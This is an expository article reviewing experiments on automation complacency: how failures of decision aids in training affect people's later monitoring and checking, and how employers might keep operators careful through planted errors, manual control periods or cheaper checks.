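Effort and attitude can also affect whether people correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. If trust has the same effect as a favourable attitude, an operator whose trust has recovered could be more willing to accept a doubtful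 diagnosis, even if they open as many readings as before.

### Measuring attention as well as clicks

Many studies of checking treat looking as evidence of thinking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, and counted a fixation of more than 200 milliseconds as active processing. The practitioners looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer for complex code, although people had written all of it. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score how many the practitioners found, so the longer looks could reflect a better review or curiosity about the label.

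A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Researchers also need to count how often people reject correct output, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. In the first Berlin experiment, students with an aid diagnosed almost 100% of faults correctly while the aid was right, so those who later caught its wrong diagnosis had not been rejecting everything.

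But in studies of recovery, each planted error the user notices is another failure that can lower trust and change later checking. Researchers could avoid this by pausing the simulation at unpredictable moments after correct diagnoses and asking what the last reading showed. The questions might make people more attentive, so a comparison group would have to work without them.

The Berlin students answered recall questions only once, at the end. Their steady AVIS scores therefore show that they kept opening the readings as their trust recovered, but not that they kept reading them with the same care. If their recall had worsened from block to block, their attention would have relaxed as their trust returned, even though they kept opening the readings.

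## How long a failure keeps people careful

In the experiment where trust recovered, the early failure affected checking for the whole session, about two hours. Drivers in a simulator relaxed as soon as the car stopped swerving. A hospital or a flight school can't learn from either result whether a failure in training will still make people careful at work a month later.

Several researchers have planted failures in training to see what people learn from them. If the negative feedback loop is as strong as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey concluded, a trainer might be able to start it before a long run of correct output makes people careless.

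### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults in training

The Berlin group first planted wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 people using the spacecraft simulation. During training, everyone heard that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning.

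The training's effect on errors is much less certain. About five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one. Assuming 12 participants per group, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had occurred in the same group. The experiment could show a change in checking, but it had too few participants to show reliably whether the training prevented wrong repairs.

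Bahner and colleagues then had the aid miss faults instead. They trained engineering students on ten faults and analysed the results of 23 students. For one group, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults, while for the other it reported and diagnosed them all correctly. The researchers told both groups that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. They also asked the students to write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, which ensured that students in the first group knew the aid had missed something.

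The test followed on the same day and lasted 100 minutes, with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. To measure monitoring, the researchers counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while no alarm was on. Students who had seen misses in training opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only heard the warning (F(1,21) = 4.37, p < .05).

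That result is statistically significant but imprecise. From the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about nine readings a minute. The difference did not change detectably over the nine faults, so the effect showed no sign of fading during roughly the first hour.

When the aid missed its first fault of the test, the difference between the groups was dramatic.

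| Missed fault | Failed to notice in time: misses in training | Failed to notice in time: warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 10 | 18% | 80% |
| Fault 13 | 18% | 22% |

These percentages match 2 of the 11 students who had met two misses in training and 8 of the 10 who had been given a general warning for the tenth fault, and 2 of 11 and 2 of 9 for the thirteenth. The warning evidently did little to prepare students for the first miss, but after that one miss the warned students did almost as well as those who had met two in training. The thirteenth fault was probably not just easier to spot, because the students who had met misses in training did no better on it than on the tenth. However, only two correctly reported faults came between the misses, so the improvement shows how quickly people learn from a failure but not how long they remember it.

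It is less clear how the training helped. Students who caught the first miss had not opened detectably more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it, though with so few students, the study could have missed a real difference. Training may also have taught students what an unreported fault looks like, so they learned more from the same number of readings.

### A lesson about one kind of failure

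The two experiments produced opposite patterns, which Bahner and colleagues interpret as evidence that people learn about the particular function that failed.

| Failures shown in training | Monitoring while no alarm was on | Checking of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | No detectable change | More thorough |
| Missed faults | More frequent | No detectable change |

Half of the results in this table are null results from small groups, and the result for monitoring after wrong diagnoses came from an exploratory analysis. Still, each measure changed in one of the experiments, so both were sensitive enough to detect a change. The opposite patterns are therefore better evidence of a specific lesson than either experiment alone.

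The students' behaviour also made sense given what they had seen. Those who trained with missed faults had seen the aid give eight diagnoses, all correct. They had learned that a fault could be present when the aid reported none, but they had no new reason to doubt the diagnoses it did give.

Neither group did well on the wrong diagnosis at the end, which about 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed. By then the warning-only group had also seen two misses, so a comparison of the groups at this point can't isolate the effect of training. But the high overall error rate shows that recently experiencing one kind of failure did little to protect students against another. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened only 49%. Their earlier checking habits predicted the outcome much better than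 the misses they had just seen.

The error rate was also much higher than the 21% in the experiment with wrong diagnoses, and the difference in training cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all five errors in the earlier experiment came from a warning-only group of 12, that group's error rate would have been only 42%. Misses may make people more willing to act on the alarms an aid does give. People monitoring drones showed this tendency when their collision-warning aid was prone to misses. But the spacecraft experiments also differed in other ways, and neither was designed to test this explanation.

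Bahner and colleagues think it is good for people to distinguish between an aid's functions. An operator who doubts only the function that failed can keep benefiting from the others without wasting time on unneeded checks. They contrast their results with Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's earlier finding that distrust of one function spreads to others in the same system. Both findings may be right, since a person could trust the whole system less but change their behaviour only towards the part that failed. Bahner and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because they measured behaviour, not trust.

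Specific lessons make more work for trainers, who have to demonstrate each important kind of failure separately. That may be manageable for an aid that only reports and diagnoses faults. But a chatbot can invent a reference, add up a column wrongly, misread a document or leave out an exception, and no short course could cover every possibility. It would make sense to concentrate training on failures that do serious harm and that users are unlikely to notice on their own.

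### After a week

In the Berlin experiments, students encountered the planted failures only hours before the test. In another process-control experiment, the test came a week after training. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missed faults. In the three-hour test session, the aid both gave wrong diagnoses and missed faults.

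People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Experience with one kind of failure therefore did not protect them from another kind a week later, just as it had not on the same day in Berlin. Across the groups, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did, which fits Wickens and colleagues' finding that wrong advice does more harm than missing advice.

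It is harder to say whether the benefit of training lasted. The high error rate after training with misses doesn't by itself show that people trained with wrong diagnoses were still checking more than they would have without that training. The evidence on trust is clearer. Training had left the groups with different levels of trust, and these differences disappeared over three hours of shared experience in the test session. If the groups still differed when they returned after a week away, the effect of training on trust had lasted through that week.

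The longest gap in any of these experiments is a week. The participants spent that week away from the simulator, so the gap tested whether they forgot the failures, not whether a long run of correct output made them careless. Someone who uses an aid at work for a year has time to forget a failure and may also see thousands of correct outputs.

One experiment suggests that an aid's current reliability can matter more than its reliability in training. Forty people trained for three hours with a system that was right either every time or only half the time. They then took a two-and-a-half-hour test in which the system was right either every time or 60% of the time. People became complacent when the system was highly reliable during the test, and its reliability in training had no strong effect on their performance or complacency.

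These participants could choose among six levels of automation, and their preferences varied widely. Having this choice may have hidden an effect of training, since a wary operator could leave less to the system instead of checking it more. The result is still a reason not to assume that memorable failures in training will keep people careful once the system starts to perform well.

Researchers could measure the effect over months using records that many workplace systems already keep. They could count how often people open the evidence behind an aid's output, and compare people who recently encountered a failure with colleagues who haven't. Careful people notice more of the failures that occur naturally, which would bias the comparison. Researchers could avoid this bias by planting a failure for randomly chosen people and tracking everyone's checking for several months.

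### What people learn from a failure

A failure can also teach people the wrong response. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, used a simulated machine to study what operators do when an instrument fails but a backup is available. The backup helps only if operators attend to it. Trained operators instead adopted a poorer decision rule. For example, an operator with a faulty temperature gauge might start shutting the machine down early as a precaution and never look at the second gauge.

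The operators might not have noticed that the instrument had failed, so a follow-up experiment added warnings that forced participants to notice. The participants still did not switch to the backup instruments. They failed the simulation and then adapted in ways that led to further failures. Trainers may therefore need to show people which independent reading would have revealed a failure and let them practise using it.

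Many users of AI tools get no warning when they have been misled, and they can't reliably tell on their own. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues studied medical students who made diagnoses before and after using an AI system. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their answers, but not reliably whether the change was for the better. Students whose accuracy worsened have no failure to remember if they never learn the correct diagnosis. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining practice on cases with teacher-led discussion, where students would learn the correct diagnoses.

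People with general education about AI can still be misled by its errors. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy diagnosed six cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT and were free to reject them. Half the physicians received only correct suggestions, while the other half received deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

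The trial can't support the newsletter's conclusion that this is not an education problem, because all the physicians had the training and we don't know how much worse they would have done without it. An average over six cases also can't show whether they checked more after the first error. In another experiment, when programmers learned which of their solutions had failed, they recognised more hidden defects in the next set of AI-written programs but did extra checks no more often than before.

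Clear information about errors may still help people who have not yet experienced a failure. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments set in a medical context, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first, they described the same rate of wrong recommendations either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error, much as "right 80% of the time" can be restated as "wrong 20% of the time". Emphasising the risk did more to reduce the influence of the AI's biases on people's decisions.

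An experiment on hiring also found that people checked more when they were told about errors the system could make. Telling them they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. These results look more favourable to warnings than those of the spacecraft experiment, in which most warned students overlooked the first fault the system missed. But that experiment had no group without a warning, so it shows only that experience worked better than a warning alone. Its warning was also general, and the students had to remember it while doing several other tasks.

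### Keeping people careful at work

If the effect of one failure is specific and may fade, employers need a measure that keeps working after training. They could repeat the failures, return some of the work to people, or make checking easier. These measures act on different things, and all have drawbacks.

Failures in training mainly affect whether people decide to check, because they give people a concrete reason to expect a certain mistake. They may also direct attention to the signs of that mistake. In the experiment with missed faults, students took 4.6 extra readings a minute, or almost 280 an hour if they kept up that rate. That much extra checking may be reasonable if a missed fault could kill a crew, but not if it would take only a few minutes to repair.

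Too many failures can also put people off an aid altogether. When participants at Dalhousie University started with an aid that was wrong half the time, their trust kept falling even after the aid became completely reliable. A trainer can reduce this risk by showing only a few failures along with plenty of correct output, and explaining how common each failure is in practice.

#### Planted errors during work

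An employer could also occasionally insert a known error into an aid's output and reveal it before anyone acts on it. For example, a hospital might add a wrong suggestion to a radiologist's list and tell the radiologist straight after the decision whether they had caught it. The best support for this idea in the Berlin work comes from students who had only heard a warning. After a single miss during the test, the share of faults they overlooked fell from 80% to 22%.

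When an employer plants errors in an aid's output, the next output is more likely to be wrong, so people have more reason to check it. If the employer announces the practice in advance and identifies each planted error afterwards, people can still judge the aid itself accurately. They may trust it highly and still check, because the next output could contain a planted error. Planting errors secretly would make the aid seem less reliable than it is, and could lead people to abandon it. Even an employer who announces the practice will need to plant different kinds of error, since people may otherwise learn to look for only one kind.

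A simple calculation shows when this might be worthwhile. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, a check takes 12 seconds, and an undetected error costs four hours. The employer plants 20 errors among the 1,000 diagnoses, and each takes a minute to deal with. If people check everything:

time spent = (1,000 × 12 seconds) + (20 × 1 minute) = 3 hours 40 minutes

If checking always catches the real error, which then takes a minute to deal with, it saves 3 hours 59 minutes compared with no checking. That is slightly more time than the programme of planted errors takes. If checking catches only 90% of real errors, the average saving falls to about 3 hours 35 minutes, which is less than the programme takes. If an undetected error wasted only four minutes, the programme would take far more time than it saved. Whether planting errors is worthwhile therefore depends on how serious real errors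 are and how well people notice them when checking.

#### Handing control back

Designers can also return a task to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes this as a well-established way to prevent the decline in monitoring that automation often causes. Its computer model reproduces the benefit, along with the effects of task complexity and variable reliability. Reproducing these known findings makes the model a plausible account of how complacency develops, but it is not a new test of whether returning the task works.

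This measure mainly affects attention, because a person running a process by hand must follow what it is doing. It might also preserve the skills needed for a thorough check. For example, regular practice at manual repairs might have kept the Berlin students who had the most automated aid from skipping the control actions in the hardest checks.

During periods of manual control, people do some of the work the automation was meant to take over, and they may make mistakes. Manual practice can also raise their self-confidence until they prefer to keep working by hand, which would hurt performance if the automation does the job better. Keeping the manual periods short and scheduled, with an automatic switch back to automation afterwards, would limit that risk.

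#### Making checks cheaper

Designers can make errors easier to find instead of trying to make people more worried about them. If an undetected error wastes four minutes, for example, a 12-second check breaks even when one output in 20 has an error. Cutting the check to three seconds lowers that rate to one in 80. This works even if the operator's trust doesn't change and nobody remembers a failure.

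An aid could show the two or three readings that would distinguish its diagnosis from the most likely alternatives, next to the button that confirms the diagnosis. These readings would have to come directly from the instruments, because a summary written by the aid could repeat a mistake in its diagnosis. Designers also have to be selective, because if the screen showed every available reading, people might spend longer searching for the useful ones than they previously spent opening them.

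Easier checks also waste less of an overcautious user's time, and they are less likely than planted failures to make someone abandon a good aid. But people may not take in the evidence even when it is in front of them. A designer could ask the user to enter the critical reading before confirming a diagnosis, which would help with attention but add back some of the effort. That extra step would be easiest to justify for the few decisions where a wrong answer does serious or irreversible harm.
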